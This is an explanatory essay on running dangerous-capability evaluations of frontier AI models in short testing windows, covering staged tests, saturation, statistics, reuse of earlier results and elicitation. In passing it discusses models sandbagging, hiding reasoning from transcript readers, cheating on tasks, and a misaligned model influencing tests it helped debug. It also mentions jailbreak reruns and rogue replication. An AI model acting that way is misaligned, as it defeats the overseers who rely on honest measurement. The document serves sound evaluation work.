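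In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. Keeping the tests secret has a reasonable purpose, since a detailed cyber test could help an attacker, but it also makes it harder for everyone else to choose what to test first. An independent tester with five days cannot tell which cyber abilities the government has already examined, so they cannot judge how much another cyber test would add.

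## Running quick tests before slow ones

After choosing which threats to examine, testers have to order the tests for each one. They usually start with tests that take hours and move on to slower ones only where the quick results raise concern. This saves time only if some models fail the quick tests, and by 2026 the strongest models were passing many of them.

### The stages and how long they take

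On the first day, testers run automated question sets and short tasks. Software sends the questions and marks the answers, so testers can run hundreds in a few hours. The biology and chemistry tests in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) follow Meta's risk framework. They include public question sets, such as LAB-Bench and WMDP, and private ones on abilities relevant to harmful agents. These tests cover knowledge and experimental design, but not every ability that could help an attacker in practice.

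Where the scores are high, experts follow up with red-teaming, in which they try to plan a harmful project with the model's help and then rate how useful the model was. Testers can run medium-length tasks on the same days.

Long agentic runs and human uplift trials come last. In an uplift trial, one group works on a task with the model and a control group works without it. These slower tests sometimes show that a model is less dangerous than its results on short tests suggested. In cybersecurity tests for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself.

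The durations below come from two of Anthropic's 2026 *System Cards*, for Claude Opus 4.6 (February) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September).

| Test | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Mythos 5.1 | Up to 2 hours per attempt, 8 attempts |
| Same task, with reports on earlier attempts to learn from | Mythos 5.1 | Up to 24 hours per attempt, 8 attempts |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Mythos 5.1 | Up to 24 hours per attempt, 8 attempts in each of 5 conditions |
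| Research exercise pairing biologists with AI experts | Mythos 5.1 | 16 hours |
| Creative biology uplift trial with 20 biologists | Opus 4.6 | Up to 20 hours over 3 days |
| Virology protocol uplift trial | Opus 4.6 | 3 days |
| Biology red-teaming by CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 1 week |

Running attempts in parallel can shorten some of these tests. The virus-shell task could take 40 days if its 40 attempts ran one after another, but one day if they ran at the same time on 40 processors.

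Uplift trials are harder to shorten. The three days in the table cover only the participants' work. Organisers also have to recruit specialists to take part, and expert graders have to read the participants' answers, so a trial can't start and finish within a week unless participants and graders are already available. Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 because these tests needed more time. It then compared automated scores to check that this version was about as capable as the released one.

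The control group never uses the model, so it can do its work before access begins. The comparison is fair only if the organisers assign people to the two groups at random beforehand and give both groups the same amount of time.

A week is also too short for laboratory studies of hands-on skill, or for measuring whether a model is speeding up a company's research, which requires a long record of work with and without the model.

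Staged testing also misses some dangerous models, because a model that scores below the pass mark on the quick test never reaches the slow one. If the quick test catches 95% of dangerous models and red-teaming then catches 80% of those, the two together catch only 76%. Testers can miss fewer dangerous models by setting a low pass mark.

### What a rule-out test can exclude

Suppose a model has an 8% chance of being above the capability threshold. It takes a rule-out test with 95% sensitivity, which half of all harmless models also pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold falls to

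0.08 × 0.05 / (0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.50) ≈ 0.9%

If a model passes the quick test, the chance rises to about 14%, which is enough to justify a slower test. In this example 46% of models fail the quick test, so testers can skip the slow one for those models.

Now suppose models improve until all of them pass the quick test, dangerous or not. The chance that a model is dangerous is still 8% after the test, so testers can never skip the slow one. The quick test has become saturated, and testers need some other way to show that a model is safe.

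A low score on a rule-out test can also be misleading if the test is harder than the real-world task it represents. One SecureBio test asks models to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus while evading the screening used by DNA suppliers. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks this ability, and Anthropic plans to drop the test.

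A small budget can also make a test too hard. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 had two hours and a million tokens per attempt. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, estimates that the human comparison group had two to ten times the model's resources.

Other tests are easier than the dangerous task they stand in for. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), simple statistical features such as sequence length can solve some biology benchmarks. High scores on knowledge questions can also overstate how much a model helps in practice. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology question set where experts average 22%. Yet when PhD-level experts used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, they made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18.

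*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the general view that tests cannot yet exclude any particular harmful capability. When a model fails a rule-out test, the result is better understood as lowering the probability of danger, by an amount that depends on how well the test matches the threat.

### Which rule-out tests have saturated

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for the higher biology threshold. It was the first Claude model to pass the lower mark on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tests, and it beat human experts on a broader set. In cybersecurity, it solved almost every task in Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, when allowed 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its cyber benchmarks to track progress.

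The AI research tests had mixed results, but most were at or near saturation.

| Test | Mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 300×, about 40 hours of expert work | 427× with an experimental scaffold, 190× with the standard one |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Self-contained research tasks | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 66% |
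| Hard software problems | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |

One response from developers is to assume that the model is above the threshold and add the safeguards. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known biological weapons, and OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity. Rule-out tests for those thresholds then matter much less, and testers can spend their time on the next threshold up.

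Another response is to find harder tests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's cyber capabilities with ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them, so these tests can at least still show differences between strong models.

Developers also rely more on expert judgment. Anthropic depended heavily on red-teaming to decide whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. With so few raters, the result can depend as much on which experts are chosen as on the model.

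For AI research, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do so already. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. Each of them either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar follow-up with the other eleven, so the check as described could only lower the count. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's judgment rested mainly on this survey.

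Anthropic did not run the automated AI research tests on Mythos 5.1, relying instead on its staff's daily experience with the model and on evidence that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes the same conclusion about the next model, noting that METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. He also asks what biology result would have crossed the threshold. In a 16-hour exercise with Mythos 5.2, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

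According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has put less weight on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. A serious weakness of replacing rule-out tests with judgment is that, without a pass mark, nobody can tell in advance which result would count as a warning.

If the previous model already passed a quick test, its successor will probably pass too. In that case, testers should start the slow test on the first day and run the quick one alongside it, mainly to check that the setup works.

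### How many questions are enough

A question set that has not saturated may still have more questions than testers need. The uncertainty in a score depends on the number of questions, n, and the share answered correctly, q. The 95% interval is approximately

q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±14 percentage points with 50 questions and ±7 with 200. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

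A small question set is enough only when the score is far from the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. A model that scores 50% on 50 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 64%, and testers can stop there. A model that scores 72% on the same questions has an interval of about 60% to 84%, which includes the pass mark. If it also scores 72% on 200 questions, the interval narrows to 66% to 78%, which is below the pass mark.

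When a model scores near a threshold, a small problem set gives little evidence of which side it is on. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 47% of the hard software problems in the table above, just under the 50% mark. With only 45 problems, the interval around that score could be as wide as ±15 points. Anthropic averaged the score over ten trials, which reduces the noise from individual attempts but can't show how the model would do on other problems of the same kind.

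Adding questions to a test only reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% or 90% on OpenAI's 60-question laboratory test, depending on how refusals were counted. The intervals around those scores, about 51% to 75% and 82% to 98%, are on opposite sides of the warning level, so whether the model reached that level depends on how refusals are counted. Testing a helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse, would have resolved more of the uncertainty than asking another thousand questions.

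The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same experiment give testers less information than ten about different ones. The formula also becomes unreliable when a model gets almost all the questions right or almost all of them wrong, so testers need different statistics in those cases.

### Choosing questions by difficulty and stopping early

Testers can also save questions by choosing the most informative ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

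P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability.

A question provides a²P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that this is greatest when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability, which gives the model an even chance of being right. One such question provides about as much information as five questions with the same a that the model would get right 95% of the time.

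An adaptive test uses this formula repeatedly. It starts with a few questions, estimates the model's ability, chooses the most informative question at that level, and updates the estimate. It stops once the estimate is precise enough.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues that cut the number of questions by up to 90%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a method weighing each question's information against its cost brought the average error below 7% with fewer than 50,000 tokens, while random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing questions by low cost alone did not work. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) reports that letting an adaptive test stop early, instead of fixing its length, saved a further 32% of questions and 39% of the cost.

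These experiments measured general ability or ranked models against each other. A dangerous capability test has to place a model above or below a threshold, and an error of 7 points could easily put it on the wrong side. It therefore makes more sense to choose the questions that are most informative at the threshold, even if the model's ability is above or below it.

Adaptive tests also need estimates of question difficulty from earlier models' answers. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that these estimates may not exist for new or safety-critical tests, and proposes a stopping method that doesn't need them. Adaptive selection can't fix a saturated test, because there are no hard questions left to choose.

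An adaptive test may save less time than the reduction in questions suggests. Each round has to wait for the previous one, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that this increases the total running time. Models also answer different questions, which makes them harder to compare. A tester who can send 500 multiple-choice questions at once gains little from an adaptive test. Adaptive tests are more useful when each item needs an expert grader or hours of computing.

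A fixed subset is a simpler option. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes choosing informative questions in advance and giving the same ones to every model. Testers can then run them all at once, but the score may be less accurate for any particular model. A subset chosen for weak models can also become too easy for stronger ones. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, the most informative questions in one benchmark changed from very easy to very difficult during a single model's training.

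Stopping early creates a further problem if testers keep checking the results, because each check is another chance for random variation to look like a clear answer. If a model's true score is exactly at the pass mark and testers stop as soon as the 95% interval excludes the mark, they will wrongly conclude that the score is above or below it 5% of the time with one check. The error rate rises to about 8% with two evenly spaced checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Roughly half of these errors would place the model below the mark.

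Testers can correct for this by fixing the number of checks in advance and using a stricter standard at each one. With five checks, a 98.4% interval at each keeps the total error near 5%. A Bayesian method such as the one in *Knowing When to Stop* updates its estimate as answers arrive, and its probabilities remain valid with more frequent checks if the starting assumptions are right. But it does not by itself guarantee a fixed error rate. With a short testing window, the easiest plan is probably to check once after 50 questions and once after 200.

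### What to prepare before access

Testers can do much of the work before they have the model. They can build the test environments and try them with an older model, which should reveal missing tools, broken tasks and answers that the software fails to record. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests that Opus 4.6 itself would take, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its results. Fixing the tests earlier, with a different model, reduces this risk.

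Testers should also check graders in advance. An automatic grader should mark sample answers that experts have already judged, including unusual correct ones. For work that only people can grade, testers can agree on the scoring rules and book the experts beforehand.

Human baselines take longer to collect. The RNA task compares models with 57 people whom Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has tested since 2018. No tester could gather such a group during a testing window. Test conditions also have to stay the same from one model to the next. In Anthropic's virology trial, participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Those who used Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who used Opus 4.5, but Anthropic can't tell how much of the difference came from having one less day.

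Gekker and colleagues say a good threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, closely related to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. In its virology trial, Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important warning. After earlier rounds, it lowered the figure to 1.8, based on further analysis and advice from experts. This did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6. But a later model whose users averaged 3 would have crossed the old threshold and not the new one, so developers need to make such changes before they see the results.

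The last thing to prepare is a written plan for losing days, because the final checkpoint may arrive late or turn out to have a bug. For a five-day window, the plan might be:

| Days lost | What testers drop | What they can no longer conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra questions where the score is already far from the pass mark | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Red-teaming in the lowest-priority domain | Whether a high quick-test score there reflects real danger |
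| 3 | All new slow tests, except one in the highest-priority domain | Whether the model is below the threshold in any other domain where it passed the quick test |

Testers should protect time for reading transcripts at every step. Agreeing on the plan with the developer beforehand makes it harder for either side to drop a test because its early results look inconvenient.

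## Reusing results from earlier checkpoints and earlier models

Testers often have results from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, or from the developer's previous model, and can save some time by reusing them. Some of those results still apply to the new model, but others will mislead anyone who relies on them.

### What carries over

Tasks, graders and human baselines nearly always carry over, because they do not depend on the model. They also take the longest to make. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for cyber tests. UK AISI could then test three models on the same network.

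Scaffolds usually carry over after some adjustment. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it first tries each new model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. The model then attempts every task in a larger set six times, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take about a day, but breakdowns, task repairs and checks for cheating extend the process to at least one or two weeks.

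A finding that a model is dangerous usually applies to later versions too. Capabilities tend to grow from one version to the next, and if one has shrunk, assuming it hasn't only leads to some unnecessary precaution. A smaller or cheaper successor may well be less capable, but evaluators can ask the developer to show that it is.

Safeguards are less stable than capabilities, because developers can change them within days. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. The early variant did not refuse requests about evading DNA screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused them even with the separate filters off. A tester who reused GPT-6 Astra's refusal results would have missed this change. However, SecureBio found mixed changes in biological capability and no distinct step up, so the older capability results were still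 a fair guide.

Known safeguard failures take little effort to recheck. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods to confirm that the new model resists them. This catches old weaknesses that return but cannot find new ones.

A finding that a capability is absent is the hardest to reuse. The new model may have gained the capability, and a developer that wrongly assumes otherwise will release it without the safeguards it needs. Testers therefore need an argument that little has changed, and it should cover four conditions:

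- **Architecture.** A new design might do more of its reasoning out of sight, which would weaken any earlier conclusion that testers drew from reading transcripts.
- **Tools.** A clean result for a model that could not browse the web or run code is poor evidence about one that can.
- **Training incentives.** If the developer has started rewarding behaviour that could lead the model to hide its reasoning or underperform, new low scores mean less than old ones did.
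- **Expected capability.** The developer's own forecasts and other benchmark scores should place the new model close to the old one.

Even when all four hold, the old result can be reused only if the previous model was far enough below the threshold that a small improvement would not take the new model over it.

### METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the most complete public example of such an argument. METR had already concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to AI research automation or rogue replication, so it asked whether Codex-Max was an incremental step. It had defined an incremental step as a gain no larger than the gain from o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful change in architecture or in what the model could access.

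Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 80% horizons were about 30 and 26 minutes. The increase was between the predictions of METR's two trend lines, in which the horizon doubles every seven months or every four months. METR also gave Codex-Max two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. The model failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had.

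The 95% interval for Codex-Max's time horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes, far wider than the gap between the two models. But much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks in the suite, which affects both models in the same way. When METR removed seven problematic tasks, both horizons rose by about 28%. The comparison between the models is therefore more reliable than either figure alone, which is a good reason to give successive models the same tasks.

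METR then estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months. It resampled its data many times, and each resample gave one estimate of Codex-Max's horizon and one growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR projected each horizon forward at the matching growth rate, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had held equally capable models internally for that long before releasing one. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each date as the worst case, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

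METR used 20 hours as its upper bound because it believed most reasonable versions of this calculation would stay below that. It judged that a model at that level would still pose low risk from either threat. Speeding up research tenfold would require almost no human oversight, because checking and understanding AI-written code in detail can take more than a tenth of the time it takes to write, and a model that fails half of all 20-hour tasks needs more oversight than that. Rogue replication would require the model to work reliably while people tried to stop it. METR also expected models to do worse in real life than on its tasks, since agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

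A tester can use a cruder version of the calculation to decide how long a clean result stays useful. If h is the measured horizon, T the highest level still considered low-risk, D the doubling time, and g the allowance for unreleased models, the time left is

D × log₂(T/h) − g

With T = 20 hours, D = 4 months and g = 2 months, Codex-Max's central estimate gives between nine and ten months. The upper end of its interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, gives only about five months.

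The 20-hour bound is the least secure step. It rests on METR's experience with earlier systems, and no experiment has established the horizon at which either threat becomes realistic. METR might also have had difficulty identifying a model at the projected worst case with its tasks. When METR combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task, the resulting hypothetical agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours on the full suite.

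The argument also relied on OpenAI's developer assurances.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | METR's results fitted the trend expected from the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor |
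| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions |
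| The 20-hour bound was reasonable | Confidential information |

These answers support most of the four conditions, so one false answer could undo the argument even if METR's measurements were perfect. METR had chosen the 60-day allowance before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. The confidential information later made METR more confident in the 20-hour bound, but readers cannot check why.

### How the forecast held up

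OpenAI's models stayed below the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes, though by a shrinking margin. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public results on 10 April 2026. An AI-generated news article by Smith gives that model's time horizon as about 5.7 hours, less than half the worst case, under METR's standard scoring, which counts cheating as failure.

In June, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, again counting cheating as failure. The comparison is fair even though June is after the forecast date, because the 60-day allowance covers the possibility that OpenAI had a model this capable in late April. If both central estimates are right, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months after Codex-Max, faster than on either of METR's trend lines.

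The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours, so METR could not rule out a horizon above 20 hours. METR considered none of its figures robust because they depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it now relied more on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI than on its own measurement.

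The comparison is also rough because METR had made the forecast with its original task suite, but by 2026 it was using a larger one. METR (2026) warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By May it was also warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model well above METR's 20-hour bound might therefore be hard to tell from one just below it.

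The forecast covered only OpenAI. In March 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, already above the forecast's worst case for OpenAI's models in April. That worst case would have been wrong within five months if applied to the whole industry.

Trends in cybersecurity have been even less dependable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks models could complete fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Over six months, the first estimate implies growth of about 70% and the second about 140%, so an argument that looked safe in November could have failed by May solely because the estimated doubling time changed.

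### A network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the clearest case against carrying over a clean result from an earlier model. Both Astra models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were released only about two months apart.

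| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

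Zero Energy represents the internal network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a route planted for the model to find, but this one did not, so the models had to find weaknesses the builders had not intended. UK AISI reported that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its networks before.

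Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9 explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access.

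These conditions limit what the result implies about attacks on real companies. They matter less for the comparison between models, provided all three had the same head start. But UK AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the real gap in capability may be smaller than the measured gap between none and all.

Even so, a tester who saw GPT-5.6 Sol fail and assumed OpenAI's next model would fail too would have been badly wrong. The four conditions might have prevented this mistake. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, but announced in August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, so it did not expect the two models to be similar. An outside tester would have learned this in time only by asking or waiting for the announcement.

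Repeating a few short tests might not have revealed the jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar scores for the two models on small, self-contained challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. On evading detection, they scored 52% and 51%. GPT-5.6 Sol was already near the maximum on two of these three tests, so a better model had little room to score higher.

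Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. UK AISI then saw the same model break into a network with many standard defences. These findings do not contradict each other, because the targets and the starting access differed. But evaluators can't assume that a failed attack on one hardened target means attacks on all hardened targets will fail, even with the same model.

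### When company policies call for a new assessment

Developers' policies set out when earlier results are no longer enough. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, to incremental updates with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and to changes in deployment that make existing reports out of date, such as letting users train the model further. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a further assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports every few months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model, it explains how that model changes the analysis.

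Older versions of the Anthropic and Google policies used fixed triggers, such as a set increase in effective computing power or a set number of months. The newer wording ties testing to a material rise in performance, which avoids spending days on updates that change nothing. But it is partly circular, because nobody can be sure that performance has risen materially until someone has measured it.

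METR found the same problem in its own definition of incremental development, which was based on capability growth, and decided to define future assessments by inputs instead, such as calendar time or growth in computing power. An outside tester can do the same by agreeing with the developer that a clean result expires after, say, four months or a doubling of training compute, whichever comes first. It can expire sooner if the developer expects a jump in capability.

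### Drift between an early checkpoint and the final one

Most of these policies address successive models, but a single model can also change a lot before release. OpenAI said in 2025 that the checkpoints it gave testers were nearly identical to its final models. That may have been true of those models, but it is not safe to assume the same of other models.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented exception. The research group Epoch AI describes an early version from an internal checkpoint and a much stronger April version that Anthropic gave to the partners in its cybersecurity programme. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Some benchmark results, though accurate, came from this early version, which the partners did not use. These results led some people to conclude that Mythos Preview was no great advance.

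UK AISI tested both versions on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the institute as saying that no model had completed it before.

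The change from 3 to 6 successes would be weak evidence of drift on its own. If two equally capable checkpoints each made ten independent attempts and succeeded about 45% of the time, their totals would differ by three or more about 26% of the time. The newer checkpoint's first success on Cooling Tower was more informative, because the earlier one had never managed it.

Results can also change without further training. The bug that METR learned about late in its work on Codex-Max might have affected its scores, so METR had to collect most of its results again.

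### Repeat tests on the final checkpoint

Before running any tests, the tester should ask the developer which checkpoint is behind the API and what has changed since the last one, including training, tools, filters and hidden instructions. The tester can then repeat a short set of earlier tests to look for changes that the developer did not mention or notice.

The best tasks to repeat are those on which the earlier model had mixed results, because tasks of medium difficulty are best for detecting small changes. Adaptive tests use them for the same reason. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

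Detecting drift this way takes more attempts than testers might expect. Codex-Max's horizons at 50% and 80% imply that b, the slope in METR's curve, is about 0.8. At that slope, doubling a model's horizon would raise its success rate on tasks as long as the old horizon only from 50% to about 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 200 independent attempts with each checkpoint. If the tester kept the attempts from the earlier checkpoint, only the new 200 have to fit into the testing window. Using the same tasks for both checkpoints helps, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out. Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so 200 attempts spread over 50 tasks are better than 200 spread over five.

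The set also needs a few tasks that the earlier checkpoint always failed. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, so one later success does not prove that the model has improved. It does mean that the tester can no longer use the old result to claim that the capability is absent. These tasks can be slow. At its median time, GPT-6 Astra would have needed almost two days for Zero Energy, so the tester should start such runs as soon as the final checkpoint arrives.

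| Repeat test | Suggested size | Result that reopens the question |
|---|---|---|
| Medium tasks with mixed earlier results | About 200 attempts | A statistically clear rise in the success rate |
| Hardest tasks, which the earlier checkpoint always failed | 3 to 5 tasks, 10 attempts each | Any genuine success |
| Earlier jailbreaks and refusal tests | All that previously worked, plus the standard set | An old jailbreak works again, or refusals fall |
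| Transcript reading | 20 to 30 runs, including failures | New strategies, new tools or signs of sandbagging |

The sizes are rough suggestions, and nobody has tested this particular set. The tester should agree on the last column with the developer before the final checkpoint arrives, because it will be tempting to explain away an awkward result two days before launch. If one of these results appears, the tester should withdraw the old clean finding in that domain and spend the remaining days there. If no days remain, the report should list the domain as untested on the final model.

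## Why a short test can score a model below its real ability

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester has not found the prompt, tools and budget that would bring the ability out. Elicitation is the search for that setup. Testers run the model on a few tasks, read the failures, fix the causes, and try again. If they run out of time, they can report only the best score so far.

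### Elicitation as a search

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, which have an easy fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. If a model finds a software flaw but submits its answer in the wrong format, the failure is spurious, and the tester should correct the problem and try again. If the model never finds the flaw, it may have reached its limit.

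Elicitation is slow. METR hoped that a small, experienced team that was already set up could reach the level of elicitation in its example protocol within a month. Only the longest testing windows on record last about that long.

Suppose the model's true success rate is s₁ with the first setup, s₂ with the second, and so on. After n setups, the highest success rate a tester can have found is

max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

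Trying another setup can raise this number but cannot lower it, which is why testers treat a capability score as a lower bound.

Measured scores also partly reflect luck, so a tester who picks the highest-scoring of many prompts will tend to pick a lucky one. If ten prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester tries each on 50 fresh questions, the best of the ten will score about 61% on average. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, lists tuning on the final test questions among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70% to 80% of the set, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score.

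Following this advice makes the final score imprecise when a test is small. OpenAI's 60-question laboratory test would have only 12 to 18 questions left for the final score, and at 50% accuracy the interval would be about ±25 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and testers can avoid the problem by tuning on a separate set of tasks, as METR does. If they have to choose, a score inflated by luck usually does less harm in a dangerous capability test than an unfinished search, because the inflated score leads to unnecessary caution, while the unfinished search can miss a danger.

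### What each layer adds

Testers can improve a setup in several ways. The times below are rough estimates for an experienced team, not measurements.

| Layer | What it corrects | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | The model declines tasks it could do | Hours with a helpful-only model, days without one |
| Fixing tools and settings | Broken tools, wrong formats, a badly served model | 1 to 3 days |
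| Adapting the scaffold | The software does not suit the model | Several days to several weeks |
| Larger token budgets | Runs stop before the model has finished | Hours to days per run |
| More attempts | The model succeeds only some of the time | Little extra if the attempts run in parallel |
| Fine-tuning | Prompts do not bring out the ability | Weeks, or less if the training data is ready |

**Refusals** should be checked first because they can hide everything else. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, and so may have to make a helpful-only model specially for testing. Labels can also mislead, since models that Meta described as "without guardrails" in a cyber evaluation still refused persistently. A tester should therefore count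 refusals on the first day and check that the helpful-only model does at least as well as the normal one on harmless tasks.

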